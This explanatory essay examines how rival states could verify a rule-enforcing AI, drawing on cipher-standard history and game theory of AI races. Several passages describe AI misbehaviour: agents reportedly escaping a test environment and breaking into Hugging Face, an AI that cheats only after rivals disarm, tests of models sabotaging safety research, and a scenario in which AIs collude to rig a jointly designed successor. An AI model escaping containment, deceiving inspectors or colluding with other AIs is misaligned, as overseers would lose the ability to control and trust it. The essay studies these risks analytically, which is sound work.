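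The rival could check every decision to use force and only a sample of the other decisions. That would expose a builder that switched to a different AI for its most important orders. But inspectors would still have to judge whether each order was justified, and the AI's forces might already have carried it out by then.

Rivals could examine every decision an AI had ever made and still not discover that it would cheat, if it would do so only after they disarmed, because it would not yet have done anything wrong.

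### Looking for a second system

The Glass Perimeter can watch only the buildings that the builder has declared. Finding undeclared buildings is more like traditional arms control. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how, under the INF Treaty, 30 American inspectors lived for 13 years beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could watch for missiles because moving them takes large trucks, but someone can carry out the weights of a powerful AI on a drive that fits in a coat pocket.

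Inspectors would therefore have to look for the computers that could run a second AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest continuously monitoring power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and visiting sites where something looks odd. They also suggest that unusual readings automatically trigger an inspection, because states have been unwilling to demand one when the suspect had a powerful protector. An automatic trigger would be especially useful here because the builder of a rule-enforcing AI may itself be the most powerful state.

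Even after inspectors find a data centre, they may struggle to judge its purpose, because the same computers can train a medical AI one month and a cyberweapon the next. The nerve agent sarin, by contrast, has no civilian use.

This kind of monitoring could detect a large hidden system more easily than a small one. At best it would set an upper limit on the number of chips a second AI could be using, and a more efficient algorithm could allow one to run within that limit.

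### Whose tools the inspectors use

Inspectors today depend heavily on the companies they inspect. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days in OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report.

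METR (2026), which carried out the investigation, also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It was grateful for the access and thought bringing in outsiders early was very valuable. The Decoder reports that, for a thorough investigation, METR would want to run the models itself, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. A rival government would want at least as much, and a builder afraid of losing its methods would have more reason to refuse.

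An inspector who has to send questions through the builder can't be sure that the answers are genuine. Goyal and colleagues tested whether an inspector could tell when a developer had passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to the model's inner workings was decisive in these tests, which used 1,500 small models. When they tested ways of detecting lies by four large language models, limited access to the models' inner workings was crucial, but deeper access added little.

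An AI's maker may also build the software that monitors it. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that the main check on AI agents working inside AI companies is now other AI, which the companies often build from their own models. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the companies and test whether these monitors can be trusted. OpenAI has agreed to a first pilot. Such evaluators would see much more than outsiders do, but they would still need the company's permission to be there.

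Governments can develop their own tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used the UK AI Security Institute's methods to test whether four models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, would try to sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. A rival could prepare similar tests in secret, so that the builder could not train its AI to pass them.

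Inspecting an enforcer would also require skilled people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Many of the people best able to inspect an enforcer may therefore be working for its builder. A small community could hardly afford its own team and would have to rely on an international one, but a builder would find it harder to dismiss an international team's findings as politically motivated.

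A rival with its own powerful AI could use it to inspect the builder's, but the rival would then have to trust its own AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes how this could go wrong. In one ending, the United States and China race to build superintelligence and then make peace. They agree to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1, which is supposed to keep the treaty for both. Special chips prevent anyone from running anything else, and they work as promised.

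Each government relies on its own AI to help design and check the successor, Consensus-1. Neither government knows that both AIs have aims of their own and have rigged Consensus-1 to serve a compromise between those aims. The governments have checked which AI is running and removed the alternatives, but they still hand power to an AI that is loyal to neither of them.

The story is fiction, but an advanced AI used to vouch for another could really collude with it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests using only weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones, which makes collusion less likely, but a weaker model may not understand what the stronger one is doing. A rival could instead use several models from different makers and rely where possible on devices that people can understand completely, such as a glass splitter, though no device that simple can detect a hidden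 loyalty.

A rival far behind in AI would do better to have its engineers help build the enforcer from the start, so they could watch the builder make each change. If the builder refused, the rival could ask it to publish the design for anyone to attack, as cryptographers do with new ciphers.

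## How outsiders judged security standards designed by one country

Since the 1970s, governments, banks and companies have relied on ciphers that somebody else designed. A cipher scrambles messages so that only people with a secret number, called the key, can read them. A designer who hides a weakness in a cipher can read other people's messages for years, and users would struggle to prove that no such weakness exists. The US National Security Agency (NSA) draws particular suspicion because it both protects American messages and breaks other countries' codes.

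Outsiders have misjudged how secure ciphers were. They distrusted one whose secret features made it stronger, and many governments trusted cipher machines that American and German spies had weakened.

### Good reasons kept secret

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. The resulting cipher became an American national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. IBM published the whole method but did not explain how it had chosen the numbers in the cipher's eight central tables. Because the NSA had advised IBM, many people suspected a trap door in the tables.

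Around 1990 the Israeli researchers Biham and Shamir published a new kind of attack, which compares how a cipher scrambles pairs of slightly different messages. DES scrambles each message in 16 rounds. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, they broke an eight-round version in a few minutes on a personal computer, but the full cipher resisted the attack well. Even their improved attack needed about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing.

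Coppersmith (1994), one of the cipher's designers, then disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM's team had known about this kind of attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After talks with the NSA, the team kept quiet because an explanation would have taught other countries a powerful way to break ciphers.

The NSA helped make the Data Encryption Standard (DES) strong against clever attackers but left it weaker against anyone with enormous computers. According to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. A 56-bit key is 256 times easier to guess than a 64-bit one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. A rich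 intelligence agency could probably have done it much earlier. A rule-enforcing AI might similarly treat all the other states fairly but still leave an opening for its builder.

An honest builder could also be in IBM's position, because explaining exactly how its AI resists tampering might help people tamper with it. But its rivals could not tell this good reason for secrecy from an excuse. With DES, outsiders could not tell until they discovered the same attack themselves.

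### A Swiss company with hidden owners

Governments that did not want to depend on a great power could buy cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, used a secret CIA history to reveal that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million, through a Liechtenstein law firm that hid their names. More than 120 countries used its machines over the decades. The company sold secure models to friendly governments and rigged ones to the rest. In the 1980s, Crypto machines at times carried about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

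The owners wanted flaws that the usual statistical tests would miss and that would look like mistakes if found. In 1982 Argentina suspected that its machines had exposed its messages during the Falklands War. The company sent a mathematician who secretly worked with the intelligence agencies. He blamed an old speech scrambler and assured the Argentines that their main machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying.

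Customers could have learned little by questioning Crypto AG's staff, most of whom did not know the machines were rigged. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he knew nothing about the rigging. Some engineers did notice that the designs were weak. One of them apparently fixed Syria's machines without permission, and lost his job in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages.

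The Soviet Union and China were suspicious of Crypto AG's Western ties and never bought from it. Switzerland bought its machines but seems to have received only secure ones. GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, pointed out in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) that Swiss officials could test the machines and even influence their design. They could do this only because Crypto AG developed and built the machines in Switzerland.

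The committee also found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the hidden owners since 1993. The service collected technical details so that it could read the weakened messages itself, and later did so with American consent. A neutral country that hosts an enforcer's data centres might likewise find it more useful to cooperate with a dishonest builder than to expose it.

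The company sold two versions of its machines, so a friendly government could have examined the machines it received carefully, found nothing wrong and recommended them to a country that would receive rigged ones. The builder of an AI would not need two versions, since one AI can treat different states differently.

### A contest that a foreign design won

In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited people anywhere in the world to propose a replacement for DES. Fifteen designs entered the contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and their designers had to publish them in full and explain their choices. In 1999 NIST cut the list to five, including designs from IBM and other American companies. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and made it the official standard in 2001.

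The contest gave experts a good reason to look for flaws, because a team that broke another team's cipher improved its own chances. The NSA would also have found it hard to plant a weakness in a cipher that two Belgians had designed and other contestants were publicly attacking.

A contest still leaves some opportunity to cheat, because somebody has to choose the winner. If there was a 5 per cent chance that the NSA secretly knew how to break any particular finalist, the chance that it could break at least one of the five would have been about 23 per cent, and the NSA might have tried to steer NIST towards that one. But NIST had to defend its choice of Rijndael against a large body of published analysis, and Rijndael was also the favourite in a survey at the contest's last conference.

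In 2003 the American government approved AES for its own top-secret information. This was reassuring because if the NSA had known of a mathematical weakness in AES, another country might have found it too and used it to read American secrets. AES now protects web traffic, bank payments and phones around the world, although China and Russia also maintain their own ciphers.

### A standard with a possible master key

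Computers need unpredictable numbers to make secret keys. Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a method for producing them, came from the NSA and uses two fixed constants, P and Q. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number linking them. Only someone with that number could see a long enough piece of the output and predict everything that followed.

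In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked a colleague on the project where Q came from. The colleague replied that Q could have come from a more open procedure, which would have made it much harder for anyone to know the secret number. The colleague added that the NSA had blocked this idea and forbidden him to discuss it in public. Kelsey was in a poor position to argue. In one draft he wrote, "here's the limit of my competence", and asked several people for help, including NSA staff.

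Researchers in Norway and the Netherlands warned in early 2006 that Dual EC's output was not properly random, but NIST adopted the generator that June. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers publicly described a possible back door. NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number needed to use it, and kept the standard. Users could generate their own constants, but then their products could not get the certificate the government required.

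In September 2013, newspapers reported on NSA documents, leaked by Edward Snowden, that appeared to confirm the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. NIST immediately advised people to stop using the method. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of RSA's products. NIST (2014) then removed Dual EC from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence, and the final version of 2015 also left it out.

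No outsider has produced the secret number, so the proof is incomplete. But Bernstein and colleagues helped test what someone who knew it could do. The researchers replaced the constants in several products with new ones whose secret number they knew. In the easiest case, it took them less than three seconds to recover the information needed to read an encrypted web connection.

### Two ciphers that ISO delegates rejected

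In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for devices with little computing power. The following year the United States proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national standards bodies vote. Experts from several countries objected, largely because of Dual EC. "I don't trust the designers," the Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman told Reuters, according to iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row* (2017). A British delegate supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, but said that trust in American government participants was now "non-existent".

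Delegates repeatedly asked why the NSA had made its design choices. In 2017 the agency circulated a 22-page explanation and withdrew the weakest versions. Critics complained that the explanation mostly repeated what outsiders had already published. The NSA's representatives also declined to say whether the agency knew of attacks that outsiders had not found. "If you can't motivate your decisions, we can't trust you," said the Belgian delegate Tomer Ashur, as quoted on an East Carolina University page.

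In April 2018, delegates from sixteen countries voted on whether to continue an ISO project to standardize Simon and Speck, two ciphers designed by the NSA. Eight voted to cancel it, four voted to continue, and four abstained. The delegates stressed that they were not declaring the ciphers insecure. The rejection applied to only one standard, and the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that in November 2018 ISO published standards for using both ciphers in radio tags, which track goods.

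### Which safeguards would have helped

Explaining a design reassures outsiders only if the explanation covers every choice that could hide a weakness. DES lacked an explanation, and outsiders remained suspicious of it for years. Supporters of Dual EC argued that it rested on a famously hard mathematical problem, but that left the origin of Q unexplained. The builder of a rule-enforcing AI might likewise explain the AI's border rules at length without saying how the builder chose the worked cases used to train it.

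Designers can reduce suspicion by taking constants from an innocuous source, such as the digits of pi. This would have made a back door in Dual EC much harder to create, but it does not fully prevent sabotage. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, analyse how the difficulty of sabotaging a standard depends on which justifications the public accepts. Suppose one constant in a million has a weakness that only the designer knows about. The designer must make 20 small choices, each between two plausible options, such as pi or the square root of two. That allows more than a million recipes, with about a 65 per cent chance that at least one produces a weak constant. The designer can publish that recipe and not mention the others.

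The party that writes an AI's specification has similar opportunities to favor itself. A rule that restores every border to where it was on 1 January 2000 sounds neutral, but so would the same rule with many other dates, and the builder could pick the date that gives it the most land. A random draw can't decide which borders are fair, but the parties can use one for choices that should be random, such as which of the AI's decisions to audit. Each state picks a secret number and publishes a hash, or fingerprint, of it. Once all the hashes are public, the states reveal their numbers and add them up, and the total determines the choice. Nobody can steer the total if at least one state chose its number at random and all of them reveal what they chose.

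Rival reviewers worked well in the AES contest, but finding a fault is not enough if the reviewers cannot stop the project. Outsiders found faults in Dual EC before NIST adopted it, and Crypto AG's own engineers found faults in its machines, but neither group could block the flawed designs. The ISO delegates had votes, so they could block a design. Reviewers of a rule-enforcing AI would need similar power before the rivals stand down.

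A builder might also offer to be bound by its own enforcer, just as the American government uses AES. This would prove little if the enforcer secretly favoured its builder. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had intended to use Dual EC itself. The NSA could have done so safely even if the back door was real, as long as nobody else had the secret number needed to use it.

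### The price of being caught

Simon and Speck may have been good, honestly designed ciphers that delegates rejected because of the NSA's earlier conduct. Suppose a delegate thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that an NSA cipher has a hidden flaw, and that experts would find such a flaw half the time. If they find nothing, the delegate's estimate falls to about 1 per cent. But if Dual EC has raised the first estimate to 20 per cent, the same result lowers it only to 11 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent, the experts would have to be able to find 96 per cent of hidden flaws. A builder with a record of cheating would therefore need to allow much more thorough inspection than one with a clean record to earn the same trust.

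Exposure does not always do so much damage. After the salesman's arrest and the publicity that followed, at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts with Crypto AG, according to Miller. Iran, which had arrested him, started buying again almost immediately. The CIA bought out its German partner and kept the operation going until 2018. Many customers never got around to replacing their machines.

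Even a severe penalty may come too late to deter cheating. By the time ISO delegates rejected the NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers, American intelligence had been reading messages encrypted on Crypto AG's machines for decades. The NSA also needed other countries' votes to make its ciphers an ISO standard, whereas the builder of an unbeatable enforcement AI might not need their approval.

### Where the comparison breaks down

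Users could stop using Dual EC without waiting for a new algorithm, because NIST's guidance already contained three alternatives. Switching could protect future messages, though not those a spy had already read. A community under a captured AI enforcer would have no alternative to switch to.

Experts can also study a cipher in ways they cannot yet study a trained AI. The instructions for AES fill only a few pages, and people have been trying to break it for more than 25 years. Unlike a published cipher, an AI may behave differently when it is being tested.

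It is also easier to agree on what a cipher should do than on what a rule-enforcing AI should do. The teams in the AES contest all wanted to keep messages secret, and a successful attack settled whether a design was secure. Rivals who disagree about a fair border or a child's right to leave a community have no similar test to settle their disagreement.

An open contest between finished enforcers would be dangerous, since each entry might be powerful enough to take over the world. There might also be only one team able to build an enforcer. A contest to write the enforcer's specification would be safer. Rivals could submit drafts and check each other's drafts for hidden advantages, and the builder could agree to use the winning draft even if a foreign team wrote it. The rivals would then have good reason to trust the text, but they would still need to check that the builder had trained the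 AI to follow it.

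## How distrust leads rivals to build their own enforcer

If a country distrusts someone else's rule-enforcing AI and starts to build its own, the first builder will fear the new enforcer just as the country feared the original. Both then have reason to hurry and skip safety checks, and they may end up in a race neither wanted. The choice is easier with ciphers, because a country that distrusts American ones can write its own, as China and Russia have, without making anyone else less safe.

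### Racing out of fear and racing for the prize

Suppose two states can each hold back from building an enforcer or race to build one. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. Each state does best if both hold back, and races only because it fears being left behind. If a state thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will hold back, holding back is worth 1.8 to it on average and racing is worth 1.6, so it holds back. If it thinks the chance is 40 per cent, the figures are 1.2 and 1.4, so it races. The two choices are equally good at 50 per cent.

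If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 4, the game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each state gets 1 more by racing than by holding back, whatever the other does. A state would race even if it were certain the other would hold back. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

Evidence that the other side is holding back helps only in the assurance game. In that game, an inspection that raises a state's confidence in the other side's restraint from 40 to 60 per cent would change its decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, the state would learn only that it could still gain an advantage by not holding back itself.

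To stop a race in the prisoner's dilemma, the states need a way to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing alone brings back the assurance game, in which they still have to trust each other. A penalty of 2 for racing in any circumstances removes that need. Racing then earns 2 if the other state holds back and −1 if the other races too, so each state does better to hold back whatever it expects the other to do. Off-switches held by rivals are an attempt to create such a penalty.

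Two peaceful states can still end up racing in an assurance game. Suppose one is 90 per cent sure that the other is peaceful, but thinks a peaceful state has a 50 per cent chance of racing out of fear. It then puts the chance of restraint at only 45 per cent, so it races. If the other state reasons in the same way, both race, as each predicted the other would.

Talk of a race can therefore help start one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and advise the United States not to provoke it into a race.

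### Which game the states are playing

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives a condition that distinguishes the two games. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One country will win the race to develop AGI and get *A*, and the other will get *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because a catastrophe becomes more likely.

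Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so the advantage it gains is worth

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

If this is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in an assurance game.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the advantage is worth 20. Both countries then accelerate if *c* is 10. If *c* is 30, joint caution is stable, because each country gets 60 from it and would get only 50 by accelerating alone. But if the other country accelerates, a country gets 10 by being cautious and 30 by accelerating too. A country should be cautious only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will be.

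Evidence that a rule-enforcing AI will be fair can change a rival's payoffs as well as its beliefs. If the winner will build such an AI, the value of coming second, *B*, depends largely on how fair the loser expects the AI to be, so the builder can influence *B*. Suppose good evidence about the specification raises *B* from 20 to 70. The advantage from accelerating alone then falls to 7.5, which is less than the smaller *c* of 10, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

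Restraint may also weaken as AGI gets closer. In another version of the model, AGI arrives at random after some number of rounds, and the countries earn ordinary profits until then. Suppose each country chooses one pace and keeps to it, and caution earns 2 more per round than racing, perhaps because it causes fewer accidents. With *B* back at 20 and *c* at 10, joint caution is stable only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 17 per cent. Cautious countries could therefore start racing merely because they came to expect AGI sooner.

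The calculation assumes that both countries judge the danger to be equally large. If one thinks *c* is 30 and the other thinks it is 10, the first may hold back while the second does not. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also concludes that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

### What makes a race more dangerous

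States that race also have to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this decision. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If that team chose precautions of 0.8, its AI has an 80 per cent chance of working and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

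Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

The table gives the chance of a disaster when *μ* is 0.5, a value at which a team can gain more by neglecting safety than by being skilled.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's skill |
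|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, because a team that is less bothered by losing will take fewer risks to win. If enmity (*e*) fell to 0.25, two teams that knew nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, would take every precaution.

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team's carelessness matters only if it wins, and with more competitors it is less likely to win, so it worries less about its own mistakes. But extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because weak teams then take the most risks, and extra teams make it less likely that a weak one wins.

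When everyone's skill is public, the leader cuts its precautions just enough that overtaking it isn't worth the risk. With *e* at 0.5, a leader 0.1 ahead in skill chooses precautions of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. A leader 0.5 ahead takes every precaution. Teams that don't know how close the race is can't adjust their precautions this way.

In this model, enmity can come from distrust alone. Suppose a state would be as happy under a fair enforcer built by a rival as under its own, but thinks a captured enforcer would be as bad as a disaster. Its enmity then equals the probability that the rival's enforcer is captured. A builder that lowers this probability makes its rivals less likely to attack it and more careful if they race.

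Inspection could therefore have two opposite effects. Evidence that the specification is fair lowers enmity, but evidence of the builder's progress may show its rivals that they are close behind. In the table, halving the enmity between two teams cuts the risk from 75 to 50 per cent if they learn nothing about each other's skill, but only to 67 per cent if they learn everything. Inspectors would do best to report on the rules and reveal as little as possible about the AI's abilities, though they could hardly look for a hidden second system without learning something about the abilities of both systems.

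The model gives teams no option to stop, and at maximum enmity, a disaster is no worse for a team than losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes both assumptions. Two states each decide whether to pause or race. Pausing makes a state's AI completely safe but slows the state down. Racing brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe does damage *C*, which can be greater than 1.

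The outcome depends on how large *C* is. Suppose that the states are equally capable, that the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and that racing greatly improves a state's chances. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then give three ranges:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race. The paper calls this "Preemption".
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, called "Trust".
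- If *C* is above about 8.9, both states pause whatever they expect of each other. This is "Safe Harmony".

A state might therefore race because it expects its rival to, even if it thinks a catastrophe would be eight times as bad as victory would be good. If a safe loss were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the two boundaries would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

A fourth outcome, "Subversion", occurs when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the weaker state races to catch up. For example, a state with a 12 per cent chance of winning if both paused could raise that chance to 38 per cent by racing alone. If *C* were 2, it would race if it believed losing was worth nothing, but pause if it believed losing was worth 0.4. A builder that is far ahead may therefore do more for its own safety by convincing the weaker state that the enforcer will be fair than by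 slowing down.

Roussel and colleagues also say that doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence favours a pause. But in their equations one state always wins, so the doubt they model is about which state wins. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any government thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough to justify a pause.

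### Sabotage as an alternative to racing

A state that doubts it can win a race may try to stop the race. Hendrycks and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can already deter one another in this way, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals could secretly sabotage its training runs or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. They would have reason to do so because an AI under the builder's control would threaten them, and an AI out of control would threaten everybody. A state that expected this response would not try to dominate the others with AI.

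The threat of sabotage can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In the example where racing alone is worth 4, suppose successful sabotage would reduce that to 1. If sabotage has more than a one-in-three chance of working, racing alone is worth less on average than the 3 each side gets from joint restraint, so joint restraint becomes stable.

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is less sure that the threat would work. He breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as its rival. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens too, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance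 that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 per cent.

China might hold back from sabotage because it feared retaliation or expected to catch up by copying American advances. It might also struggle to decide when to act, since the United States could expand its computing power in many small steps, none alarming enough to start a war over. But Delaney thinks China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty once American power was overwhelming. He finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States by then.

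The saboteur also has to know what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons why it may not know. Spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can notice a better algorithm. American officials said DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, had surprised them. Progress may also come too quickly for a government to respond, and many separate laboratories may contribute to it. The spying itself could cause a crisis, because a state watching for danger can steal what it sees and use it to catch up.

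Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one large project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and spies recognise 80 per cent of these but also wrongly suspect 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about 30 per cent of their alarms would be real. A state that waited for better evidence might wait too long, and each side might attack early because it expected the other to.

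Sabotage is also a weak protection against a biased enforcer, because rivals can't tell from outside a data centre whether it is training a fair enforcer or a biased one. If they would attack either, the threat may stop the builder from building an enforcer, but it doesn't reward fair rules. To encourage fair rules, rivals would have to promise to spare an enforcer that passed inspection, and the builder would have to believe them.

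Open war over AI seems less likely than secret sabotage. Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war unlikely in their working paper for the American research organisation RAND, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that war would break out. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to destroy the other side's programme. China and the United States also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over work that looks harmless.

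These reasons may weaken as AI improves. According to Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark, the RAND research suggests that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". The builder of a rule-enforcing AI wants people to believe that its AI is powerful, because nobody would give up an army for an enforcer that might not work. Data centres are already targets in ordinary wars. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see its rival gaining a decisive advantage.

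Burdette and Demelash also find that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one. The first builder could therefore launch a preventive attack on a rival that responds to distrust by starting its own enforcer. If the rules forbid a second enforcer, the builder might even describe the attack as enforcing them.

Other researchers at RAND would rather make falling behind less dangerous. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons however the race unfolds. If such defences raised the payoff for holding back alone in the assurance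 game from 0 to 0.5, a state would hold back if it saw more than a one-third chance that its rival would too, down from one-half. The defences would stop helping once an enforcer became strong enough to overcome any of them.

### Why other powers built their own satellite navigation

States also build their own version of a technology when they fear that its owner might deny it to them. The American armed forces run the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites let receivers on the ground calculate their position. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so a position could be wrong by as much as 100 metres. President Clinton ended the policy in May 2000, and in 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not have this capability.

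Removing the capability from new satellites came close to a foreclosure guarantee, since no later president could order those satellites to bring back the errors. Europe, China and India built their own systems anyway. In 2016, Europe's Galileo began offering services and India finished launching its seven-satellite regional system. China completed its worldwide BeiDou system in 2020.

After the American concession, these governments still had good reason for their greatest fear, which was losing GPS in a war. When Clinton ended the deliberate errors, he also said that the United States had shown it could deny GPS signals in a region if its security was threatened. The United States also kept a separate encrypted signal for its own forces and approved allies. The builder of a rule-enforcing AI could make the same mistake by giving up one obvious way to cheat while keeping another that its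 rivals fear more.

Past conflicts made the danger seem real. According to Indian accounts, the United States refused to provide GPS data during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan. The South China Morning Post reported in 2009 that Chinese officers suspected interference with GPS after losing track of two missiles fired near Taiwan in 1996. A government planning for the next war would not wait for proof that the United States had done anything to the signal, which neither account provides.

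Besides distrust, European governments were motivated by wanting contracts for their space companies and by fear of depending on American technology. President Chirac of France warned in 2001 that without Galileo Europe would become a vassal of the United States. Planning for Galileo and BeiDou had begun before Clinton's announcement, and governments rarely cancel a large project just because one argument for it has weakened. Japan, which depends on the United States for its defence, designed its own satellites mainly to make GPS work better over Japan.

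A rival that joins someone else's project may decide it needs its own if its partners treat it with distrust. In 2003 China agreed to invest about €200 million in Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. It was excluded from sensitive parts of the work, and then put its effort into a worldwide system of its own.

The owner of the first system may also fear the new one. American officials objected to Galileo partly because an enemy could use it, and jamming it might have meant jamming the American military signal as well. To reassure them, Europe agreed in 2004 to change its signal so that American forces could jam Galileo in a war zone and keep using their own signal.

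The duplication did little harm. A modern phone can use several satellite systems at once, and when Galileo failed for several days in July 2019, most users' devices relied on the others. Satellite systems can coexist because none has to overrule the rest, but two enforcers that disagreed about a border could not both have final authority.

### What OpenAI's founders feared

Distrust has also helped to create rival AI companies. Some of the best evidence is in emails disclosed in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company he helped found. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. In 2016, Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would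 be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy.

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. Within two years they were arguing about which of them would control it. In September 2017 they discussed setting up a company that could raise more money. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as others joined the board.

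Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied a week later in an email he wrote with Greg Brockman, another founder. They feared the proposed structure would let Musk end up with absolute control over AGI. Musk had said he did not want this, but they thought he might decide to keep control once the company was making real progress. Musk had also told them their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company on course to build AGI would matter much more than any individual in it.

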